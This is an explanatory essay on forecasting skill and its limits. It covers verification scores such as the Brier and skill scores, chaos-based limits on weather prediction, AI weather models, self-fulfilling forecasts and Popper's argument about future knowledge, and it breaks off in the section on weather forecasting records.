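# Can forecasts of technological change be made more accurate with effort?

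## How forecasting skill is measured

Technological forecasting is the practice of estimating when a technology will reach a given capability, what it will cost and how widely people will use it. Governments rely on these estimates to set budgets and write regulations, and laboratories and funders rely on them to choose projects. They can all also spend money on the forecasts themselves, including on data, computing power, trained staff or more hours per question. Does spending more make the forecasts better, and up to what point?

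Meteorologists, who can check their forecasts every day, developed many of the tools for measuring forecasting skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, distinguishes accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to what happened, from skill, which is how much more accurate they are than a baseline forecast that needs no expertise. Weather forecasters usually take as their baseline either the long-run average for the place and season ("climatology") or the assumption that nothing will change ("persistence"). For a technology that improves steadily, the natural baseline is a continuation of the trend.

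Any comparison of forecasters also has to hold lead time fixed, meaning how far ahead they make their forecasts. Otherwise, one forecaster can look better than another just by answering later. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested AI language models on questions from prediction markets, where traders bet on events, and found that both the models and the markets generally scored better as the outcome drew near.

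### Scores for numbers and for probabilities

When the forecast is a number, such as a temperature or a price, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and actual numbers. JWGFVR gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts that miss by between 1 and 6 degrees Celsius. The squared misses add up to 100, so the mean squared error is 10 and the RMSE is about 3.2 degrees. The 6-degree miss alone contributes 36 of the 100. Squaring gives large misses more weight, which suits a planner who fears them but can also tempt forecasters to stay close to the average.

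Whether 3.2 degrees is good depends on how much the temperature moved about. The skill score takes account of this by dividing by the baseline's error:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecast}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast only as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. If the long-run average in the temperature example is 14 degrees, forecasting 14 degrees every day would have given a mean squared error of 50.8. The actual forecasts therefore have a skill of 1 − 10/50.8, or about 0.80.

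Many questions about technology have yes-or-no answers, and a sensible forecast for such a question is a probability. The standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

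Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) and illustrated it with ten real forecasts of rain. On today's scale, which halves the original scores, they scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A baseline forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% every time, with a penalty of 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, or 0.21 on average. The skill of the real forecasts is then 1 − 0.095/0.21, about 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. If older records had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.22 and the same ten forecasts would have had a skill of 0.57.

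Brier also wanted a score that nobody could improve by shading an honest opinion. Suppose the best-supported probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score works out as

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerated confidence costs the forecaster points on average, and so does excessive caution.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. Brier checked this on a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could have improved their scores without new data by lowering those probabilities. But calibration alone is not enough, since the baseline forecaster in the example above, who says 30% ten times, is perfectly calibrated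 and has no skill.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy made the relation exact in 1973 by splitting the Brier score into three components. Poor calibration adds to the score, and resolution, the ability to sort likely cases from unlikely ones, subtracts from it. The third component, uncertainty, depends only on how often the event happens and equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the rain example. A forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones perfectly would have enough resolution to cancel the uncertainty term completely, so *LLM-as-a-Prophet* goes too far in describing that term as the inherent randomness of the event.

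### Why falling errors need not mean rising skill

Forecast errors can shrink because forecasters have improved or because the world has become easier to forecast. For this reason, the US National Hurricane Center reports error and skill separately. Its baseline for measuring skill at forecasting storm tracks is CLIPER5, a simple model that projects a storm's path from its recent motion and the history of past storms, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that when CLIPER5 does unusually well, the season's storms were probably easy to forecast. CLIPER5 is an imperfect gauge of difficulty, and it gets worse with lead time. From 1990 to 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the Center's errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead.

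An invented example shows how far error and skill can part. Suppose an agency forecasts some quantity every year, and over two decades its RMSE falls from 2.0 to 1.2. Over the same period the baseline's RMSE falls from 2.5 to 1.25. The agency's skill was 1 − 4/6.25 = 0.36 at the start. At the end it is 1 − 1.44/1.5625, or about 0.08. Its forecasts are 40% closer to the truth than they used to be, and most of their advantage over a rule anyone could apply has gone. US inflation forecasting went roughly this way once the economy became less volatile in the mid-1980s, as Stock and Watson (2006) showed in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*

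A planner deciding how much margin to leave should look at a forecast's error. Skill, which measures improvement over a baseline forecast, is more useful for deciding whether to pay for forecasting, because the baseline is nearly free.

Skill scores can also mislead, because they depend on the choice of baseline and the formula. Forecasters have known for decades that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either, but *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* found that this had surprisingly little effect on how they score their forecasts. The same forecasts have less skill when measured against the mix. The Hurricane Center's formula uses plain errors, while the formula above uses squared ones, so forecasts that always miss by half as much as the baseline have a skill of 50% on the Center's formula and 75% on the squared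 one.

Brier scores can also mislead when events are rare. If something happens in one case out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares its AI forecasters, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a forecast that ignores the content of every question. Technology forecasters need the same comparison, because in most years most hoped-for breakthroughs do not arrive.

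They also tend to have few scored forecasts, and skill scores are biased in small samples. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considered a forecast and a baseline that are equally good by construction, with independent, normally distributed errors. The true skill is zero, but the expected skill score over *N* forecasts is −2/(*N* − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred.

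### What effort can remove and what it cannot

On paper the maximum skill is 1. In practice some error would survive any amount of work. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, set out the usual way of dividing it. They studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 items of information gathered between birth and age nine. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the information and *f*(*X*) for the prediction. Then

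$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Any method has to give children with identical records the same prediction, and the best one is their average grade. The last term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, is the distance between the prediction and that true average. Better methods or more training cases can reduce it. The second-to-last term, irreducible error, is the spread of the children's grades around their average, and no method that works from those records can reduce it.

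The best entry in the contest had a skill of 0.19 against a baseline of predicting the average grade for everyone. One boy had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and in the term whose grades were being forecast, years after the contestants' data ended, he had moved his lessons to the basement, where he often played video games. Events between the forecast and the outcome are a large source of irreducible error, and a longer lead time leaves more room for them.

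Yes-or-no questions also have an irreducible error, the *p*(1 − *p*) in the expected Brier score above. If the best-supported probability of an event is 0.7, even a forecaster who says exactly 0.7 will score 0.21 on average.

How much error counts as irreducible depends on what information one allows. Lundberg and colleagues define it relative to the data in the contest, so adding a survey question could change it. For a question about effort, a better and broader definition is the error that would remain with the best possible use of all information available when the forecast is made. This error can still shrink from one decade to the next as new instruments and records make more information available. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) reserve the term for randomness that no future data or method could remove, and conclude that nobody can know how close a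 field has come to that limit.

Even on the broader definition, nobody observes irreducible error directly. A track record gives only the total error, and to divide it one would have to know the true probability of each event, or the true average for all cases that look alike. Most events in the history of a technology happen only once. A track record does give an upper bound, apart from luck in a small sample, because the error of the best method so far includes the irreducible part. If the best method on some set of questions has a Brier score of 0.15, the irreducible error lies somewhere between 0 and 0.15. A new method that scores 0.12 would lower the upper end of that range, but no result in the record can raise the lower end.

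Wheatcroft points out that no one can therefore calculate what share of the achievable skill a forecaster has reached. A skill of 0.4 may be close to the maximum or far below it. Researchers can find a ceiling by simulating a world whose rules they set, as *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) did for the spread of messages on Twitter. How far that ceiling applies outside the simulation depends on how closely the simulated network resembles the real one.

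### Effort, plateaus and pauses

Effort here means anything people invest to improve forecasts, such as data, computing power, staff, training, research and time per question. Few studies measure it well. Spending is the easiest input to count but often a poor guide, especially for computers, because a dollar buys far more computing than it did a decade ago. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured computing power directly in five fields, including weather prediction, and treated algorithms and everything else as a remainder. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance, though other inputs grew over the same years and may explain some of it. Headcounts can also mislead. Thompson and colleagues note that the US agency responsible for weather forecasting went from nearly 13,000 employees in 1997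 to 11,000 in 2015, so effort measured by headcount would have fallen while computing grew rapidly.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of human forecasters in a tournament on geopolitical questions, found that the time people spent deliberating and how often they updated their forecasts both helped to predict their accuracy. It is unclear how much the extra time itself helped, because able and interested people may choose to spend longer. Researchers can test this more cleanly with AI forecasters by running the same model on the same questions with more or fewer resources and logging the cost of each forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) gave 12 models research tools, and every model's Brier score improved. The share of questions on which the favoured answer of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right rose from 44% to 58%.

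A plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of skill while effort continues. A forecasting service that stops improving after losing its budget has not reached a limit. Where skill normally grows slowly over decades and swings from year to year, a few flat years are weak evidence of a plateau, since they may turn out to be a pause. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, Landsea and Cangialosi (2018) suspected that hurricane track forecasts had stopped improving, but the forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024.

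### Forecasts for AI strategy

An AI strategy forecast is one that someone uses to decide what to do about AI. It might concern when systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, how they will affect wages and growth, or how rival states will respond to each other's progress. Many of these forecasts are about dates that have not yet come, so much of the evidence on whether effort improves them has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from theory and simulations of the limits of prediction, decades of scored weather and economic forecasts, and experiments and live contests that tested people and AI systems on world events. More closely related evidence comes from old technology forecasts that researchers have since scored, tests of methods for projecting cost and performance, and the short record of forecasts about AI progress.

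## Theory and simulation: is there a ceiling on prediction?

A track record cannot show how much of the remaining error is irreducible, so researchers have looked for a ceiling on skill in other ways. Meteorologists have gone furthest, because they know the equations that govern the atmosphere and can run them repeatedly on a computer. Their practical limit is the longest lead time at which today's methods still beat the baseline. Their intrinsic limit is the longest lead time at which any method could beat it, however small the errors in the starting conditions. Effort can extend the practical limit until it reaches the intrinsic one, if one exists.

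### Errors that double at a steady rate

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and a computer model steps that estimate forward in time. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments cover the globe unevenly. The atmosphere is also chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially. Suppose the starting error is $E_0$ and it doubles every $T$ days. After $t$ days the error is

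$$E(t) = E_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the most that its users can tolerate, $E_{\max}$. Setting $E(t)$ equal to $E_{\max}$ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the useful lead time:

$$L = T \log_2 \frac{E_{\max}}{E_0}$$

A temperature forecast might start half a degree off, double its error every two days and become useless once it is 4 degrees off. The error would reach 4 degrees after three doublings, so the forecast would last six days. If better instruments halved the starting error, the error would need four doublings and the forecast would last eight days. Each further halving would add two days.

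Under this rule there is no ceiling, but longer lead times require ever smaller starting errors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated from simulations that cutting the starting error tenfold would add up to five days of lead time. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so their estimate implies that errors double about every 1.5 days. If errors always doubled at that rate, extending forecasts from 10 days to 30 would require a starting error 10,000 times smaller.

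Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who did much to found chaos theory, spent years trying to measure the doubling time. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had already issued. Yesterday's forecast for today and today's own analysis are two slightly different descriptions of the same atmosphere. By comparing the forecasts that the Centre's model went on to make from each, Lorenz could see how fast a small difference grew. Over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, he found that the smallest errors would double about every 2.4 days. Larger errors grew more slowly, and growth stopped once two forecasts had no more in common than two states picked at random. He described this with the equation

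$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE - bE^2$$

in which the first term produces exponential growth and the second brings it to a halt. The formula for lead time therefore holds only while the error is well below its maximum.

Lorenz could now estimate the ceiling from below and above. ECMWF's actual forecasts showed that it was at least as high as current skill. How quickly two runs of one model diverged showed how far ahead that model could predict if it were a perfect copy of the atmosphere. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. But he warned that the estimate might shift, because errors grow too slowly in a model that leaves out small, fast disturbances. Better models had already reduced the estimated time for errors to double from about five days in 1966 to three in 1969. If that estimate kept falling, the apparent room for improvement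 would shrink even as forecasts improved.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

Lorenz worried about the small disturbances because of a calculation he had published in 1969 in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. A cyclone a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, and each cloud contains eddies. Errors in the cyclone's position double in about three days, errors in a cloud double faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. Errors also spread from eddies to clouds and from clouds to cyclones. Lorenz calculated that even if forecasters observed every large weather system perfectly, their unavoidable ignorance of smaller features would within a day or so create errors in the large systems comparable to those caused by the poor observations of the time.

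This changes the return on better observations. A forecaster who halves the size of the smallest feature in the model gains only the time that errors take to climb from the new smallest scale to the old one, and that time gets shorter with each step. If the first halving buys $g$ days and each later one buys a fraction $r$ of what the previous one bought, the total gain is

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

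Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, works through a case in which forecasts are good for seven days and $r$ is one half. The first halving adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, and so on. Infinitely many halvings add seven days in total, so the forecasts never reach beyond day 14. In Lorenz's words, the system has a finite horizon "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". If $r$ equals 1, each halving adds the same number of days and the total grows without limit, as in the simple formula.

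The value of $r$ depends on how the energy of the flow divides among large and small motions. Physicists describe this division by a number $p$, the steepness with which energy falls off towards smaller scales. The time an eddy takes to turn over follows from its size and speed, and this gives

$$r = 2^{-(3-p)/2}$$

For ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, $p$ is 5/3, so $r$ is about 0.63 and the horizon is finite. When $p$ is 3, $r$ is 1 and there is no finite horizon. Critics objected that Lorenz had combined the equations for a flow with $p = 3$ with the energy pattern of a flow with $p = 5/3$. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* addressed this by applying the model to one flow of each kind, with matching equations, and found that predictability was limited when $p$ was 5/3 and unlimited when $p$ was 3.

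The energy of atmospheric motions falls off steeply with decreasing size at the scale of cyclones, and less steeply below several hundred kilometres. Whether there is a ceiling on weather prediction therefore depends on how strongly the small motions affect the large ones, and theory has not settled this. In 2024 Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have Lorenz's property, a question related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems.

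### Simulated estimates for weather

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by running one weather model several times from nearly identical starting states. This treats the model as perfect, so the runs diverge only because their starting states differ. Zhang and colleagues did this with ECMWF's operational model, which divided the globe into cells about 9 kilometres wide. They ran sets of ten 20-day forecasts from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty in one version, and by a tenth of that in the other.

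Anomaly correlation measures how well predicted departures from the seasonal average match the observed ones. Meteorologists usually consider a forecast useful if this correlation is at least 0.6. With realistic starting errors, the correlation in the midlatitudes, between the tropics and the polar regions, fell to 0.6 after about 10 days. With starting errors a tenth as large, it fell to 0.6 after 13 to 15 days. Three decades earlier the practical limit was about 7 days, so Lorenz's 1982 estimate has roughly come true.

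In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) used a different model on 12 cases spread over a year. They reduced the starting error to 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of its present size. Reducing it to 0.1% added 4 to 5 days of predictability, and reducing it to 10% achieved nearly all of that gain. The table compares both sets of results with what the simple formula would give if errors always doubled in 1.5 days.

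| Cut in starting error | Extra days if errors always double in 1.5 days | Extra days in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | about 1 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 50% | 1.5 | about 2 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 90% | 5 | 3 to 5 (Zhang and colleagues); nearly all of 4 to 5 (Selz and colleagues) |
| 99.9% | 15 | 4 to 5 (Selz and colleagues) |

The last row matters most. If errors doubled at a steady rate, cutting the starting error by 99.9% instead of 90% would extend the forecast by another ten days, but in the simulation it added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by fitting a curve to their results. When they reduced the starting error on that curve to almost zero, the forecast lasted only hours or minutes longer.

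Selz and colleagues also found the reason. With today's starting errors, most of the error growth happens in large, dry air currents. Once starting errors have fallen by about 90%, heat released in thunderclouds drives most of the growth, and errors there spread to larger scales as Lorenz described. The butterfly effect therefore does little harm to current forecasts and would matter only to much better ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had likewise suggested, from simulations of two winter storms, that large-scale errors often limit forecasts. In idw's *The limits of weather forecasting*, Riemer concluded that funders should pay for more observations of the atmosphere, possibly from satellites.

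In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz estimate that the intrinsic limit on weather forecasts is about 13 days. They count a forecast as failed at a threshold roughly equivalent to an anomaly correlation of 0.6. A perfect model with today's errors in starting conditions would reach 8.5 days, and ECMWF's forecasts reached 7. Better models could therefore add one or two days, and better starting conditions four or five.

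All these figures are limits on prediction within a model, and they apply to the atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. Žagar and Szunyogh raised this kind of objection to the work of Zhang and colleagues, who answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) that model error has no bearing on an intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, but model error can still make an estimate of the limit wrong. Better evidence for the estimate is that errors grew at much the same rate when Zhang and colleagues repeated one pair of runs with a US model that had 3-kilometre cells. They thought errors would probably grow faster in still finer models, so their estimate may be too high.

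The limit also depends on what is being forecast. In the same simulations, weather features smaller than 200 kilometres were predictable for less than three days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres for less than ten. In other simulations, the limit in the tropics exceeded 20 days. The two-week limit applies to large midlatitude weather systems, and the limits for thunderstorms and monthly averages are different.

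### A challenge from AI weather models

Since about 2022, AI models trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models while using a small fraction of the computing power. They also made a new kind of experiment possible. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) asked whether a model could follow the real atmosphere for much longer than two weeks if it began from the right starting state.

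They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020, 732 in all. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted those numbers slightly and repeated the process, matching first two days of weather and then gradually longer stretches up to 14 days. Ten days ahead, the mean squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, so the RMSE was about 63% lower. The smallest improvement in any forecast was 77%.

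Vonich and Hakim made 61 forecasts, one for every sixth day of the year, using more precise arithmetic and starting states fitted to 32 days of weather. These forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 27.5 days and did measurably better than chance until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state could have produced a forecast that followed the real atmosphere for a month. They suspect that small motions have only a weak effect on large ones.

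But finding these starting states required knowing the weather that followed, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find them in real time. The experiment therefore does not lower the irreducible error.

It is also unclear how accurately the corrected states describe the atmosphere. In a chaotic system, tiny changes at the start produce large ones later, so an optimiser that knows the outcome can adjust the start to cancel a model's mistakes. To test for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei with a different design. The corrections had reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%. They reduced Pangu-Weather's by 21% and made some of its forecasts worse. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not.

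The 21% shows that some of the correction was real, since changes that only exploited flaws in GraphCast would be unlikely to help a different model on average. The figure may understate the true share, because Pangu-Weather could take in only part of the corrected data. But both models learned from the same archive of past weather and may share some of the same errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) suggests that the results could be reconciled if the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slowly changing patterns remain predictable for longer. It also notes that nobody had yet repeated the optimisation with a model other than GraphCast.

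A 2023 experiment by Selz and Craig gives another reason for caution. They made the differences between starting states a thousand times smaller in both a physics-based model and the AI model Pangu-Weather. The tiny differences grew very quickly at first in the physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory requires, but not in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig found no sign of a predictability limit in Pangu-Weather, so a researcher who trusted it would conclude that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

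Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. The archives record the weather on a coarse grid at intervals of hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. The team showed the effect by training 12 networks of identical design on data from a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the data were. The networks trained on the complete data reproduced rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals.

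Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four versions move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shrinks, tiny differences begin to grow fast, and the useful lead time falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. This is weaker evidence, because a model that takes 24 steps a day can also add its own errors at each step, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version has the real butterfly effect. More strikingly, AI models can be trained to run the weather backwards. One had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, which physics makes practically impossible for the real atmosphere, so the model has learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

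So GraphCast's ability to stay on course for a month does not show that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. These results don't confirm the two-week limit either, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. Researchers could learn more by feeding the corrected starting states to a fine-grained physics-based model, in which errors do grow fast, or by finding a way to make such corrections without hindsight and checking whether forecasts still hold up in the third week. Coarse models have an advantage for forecasters today because they discard details that nobody can predict and keep the average effect of those details on what people want to know.

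### When people react to the forecast

Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about themselves, and some thinkers have concluded that this alone makes human affairs unpredictable. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a published economic forecast changes the behaviour it describes, and that a forecaster who tries to allow for this change only causes another. His *Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium* (1935) illustrates the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty and must decide whether to get off at an intermediate station or go on to Dover. Whatever Holmes expects Moriarty to do, Moriarty can anticipate that expectation.

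In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false forecast can make itself true. In his example, a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money. Forecasts of technology can also help make themselves true. For decades, chipmakers planned their investments around Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and their planning helped keep it true.

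Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, published the best answer in 1954 to the problem that announcing a forecast can change the outcome. Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of an event after a forecaster announces a probability of $p$. The forecaster needs a $p$ for which $f(p) = p$. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $f(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$. If $f$ has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some $p$, so at least one forecast remains correct after everyone has heard it.

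For example, suppose a shortage of some component is 80% likely if nobody warns of it, but suppliers expand in response to warnings, so that a public forecast of $p$ changes the chance to $f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$. If a forecaster announces 80%, the true chance falls to 32%, but a forecast of 50% will be exactly right. An accurate public forecast is therefore possible, contrary to Morgenstern's claim, but it is less informative. A forecaster who kept the 80% private would have an expected Brier score of 0.16, while the best public forecast scores 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. The forecaster also has to know $f$, which is hard to learn when there have been few similar warnings. And the Brier score doesn't measure the public benefit of a warning that prevents a shortage.

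*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by Morgenstern and John von Neumann, solved the train problem by letting both men choose at random. With the payoffs used there, Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time. An observer who knows this can forecast Moriarty's choice with perfect calibration and still have an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Where rivals gain by being unpredictable, as states sometimes do, their choices set a minimum forecast error that studying their past behaviour cannot remove.

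The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about statistical models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Such models extrapolate from how people behaved under past policies. When a government changes its policy, people change their expectations and then their behaviour, so a relation that held for decades can break down when officials try to use it. The usual remedy is to model how people make choices rather than extrapolate from their past behaviour, although a model of choices can also be wrong. Lucas accepted that the models of the day could do well at short-term forecasts while being useless for comparing policies. His critique therefore applies most to forecasts of what would happen if somebody did something new. Central banks face this problem all the time because they act on their own forecasts.

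### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, that no scientific method can predict this growth, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument bears directly on technology, and it depends mainly on the second premise. If knowledge really grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate to-day what we shall know only to-morrow". This is because anyone who could state next year's discovery would already have made it.

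Alasdair MacIntyre restated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with the example of someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, that person would have to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so would have invented it.

Nuclear energy illustrates this. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By his own account, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years later, and it depended on the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered by surprise at the end of 1938. More work on the forecast in 1933 would hardly have revealed that uranium could undergo fission.

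The main reply is that one can forecast that something will happen without knowing how. A person can predict next year's battery price from a long trend without knowing which chemistry will make batteries cheaper, because the trend reflects the combined effect of many improvements that nobody could name in advance. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would move heavier loads. Such forecasts use the same shortcut as coarse weather models, which leave out the details and keep their average effect. Popper said that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions.

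Forecasters can also get around Popper's argument by estimating probabilities. Suppose that researchers solve about 5% of the open problems of some kind each year. Then the chance that a particular one will be solved within ten years is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and a forecaster can calculate this without knowing anything about the solution. That forecast would be well calibrated over many such problems, but its expected Brier score is 0.24. To do better, the forecaster needs information about the particular problem, such as early results or a promising approach. Popper's argument allows estimates of rates and trends, but it still rules out the sharper forecasts that planners most want, which specify which breakthrough will come and in what year. Even trend forecasts are reliable only while progress continues in many small steps.

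### How predictable are people's lives?

Arguments of this kind do not show how much can be predicted in practice, but a few researchers have tried to measure it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the contest in which the best forecast of school grades had a skill of 0.19. The contest covered six outcomes and drew 160 teams. The best entries did about as well on a family's material hardship as on grades, but their skill was only about 0.05 on the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's loss of a job. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert was almost as good as the best entries, most of which used machine learning and thousands of variables.

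The teams' forecasts also resembled each other more than they resembled the truth. Because 160 teams made the same mistakes with very different methods, better algorithms would probably have added little. Better data might have added more, since the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues had detailed job, income and health records of some six million Danes, and their model predicted early death more accurately than the methods they compared it with. This suggests that effort put into collecting data can raise the kind of ceiling the teams reached.

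Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, warned that even this kind of ceiling depends on how researchers set up the question. Using Twitter data, they showed that the spread of messages can look highly predictable or almost unpredictable, depending on which messages researchers include and whether they try to predict the exact size of the spread or only whether it will be large. They urged researchers to agree on the task and the score before comparing results, because otherwise two teams can correctly report very different limits for the same system.

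They also separated two possible reasons for a low score. Success may depend on skill, meaning qualities that better data would reveal, or on luck, in which case identical messages could spread very differently and no data on the messages would help. An earlier study of Twitter by some of the same researchers, *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, explained less than half of the variation in how far messages spread, despite very rich data on the users and their past success. In its simulations, much better predictions were possible only if all messages were nearly alike in quality and the forecaster knew that quality almost exactly. A small error in judging quality sharply lowered the ceiling, which suggests that better data on the messages would have improved the predictions only slightly.

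### Returns to effort

The simple formula implies diminishing returns even without a ceiling. If halving the starting error takes, say, four times the effort, then effort has to grow fourfold for each extra $T$ days of lead time. Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing effort, and progress will slow for a service that keeps its budget constant. A finite horizon makes this worse, because each fourfold increase also adds less lead time than the one before.

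The two cases are hard to tell apart from the record alone. Suppose the first halving adds two days. If every later halving also adds two days, four halvings add eight. If each adds 90% as much as the one before, four add 6.9 days, which could look like steady progress in a noisy record, even though the total can never exceed 20 days. If each adds only 60% as much, four add 4.4 days out of a possible 5. Gains shrink in both the 90% and 60% cases, but forecasters have most of the way to go in the first and are almost finished in the second.

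Meteorologists can try to estimate the ceiling by starting two runs of a model from nearly the same state and measuring how fast they separate. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability gives no rate for it, so the rate has to come from models, and the estimate is only as good as they are. Nobody has reliable equations for an economy, a war or a research field, so nobody can run the same experiment on them. For those subjects, the available test is whether forecasters who put in more effort still gain skill.

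## Weather forecasting records: steady gains from growing effort

This test is easiest to run on weather forecasts. National weather services have scored their forecasts in much the same way for more than forty years, while they have kept adding satellites, research and computing power.

### One day per decade

Forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead have gained about one day of useful lead time per decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

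They measured this with the anomaly correlation, applied to a map of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is around 5.5 kilometres, and its highs and lows steer the weather below. At each point on a grid, the scorer subtracts the long-run average height from the forecast height, giving a forecast departure $F$. The scorer then does the same with the best estimate of what the height turned out to be, giving an actual departure $A$. The score is

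$$r = \frac{\sum F A}{\sqrt{\sum F^2 \, \sum A^2}}$$

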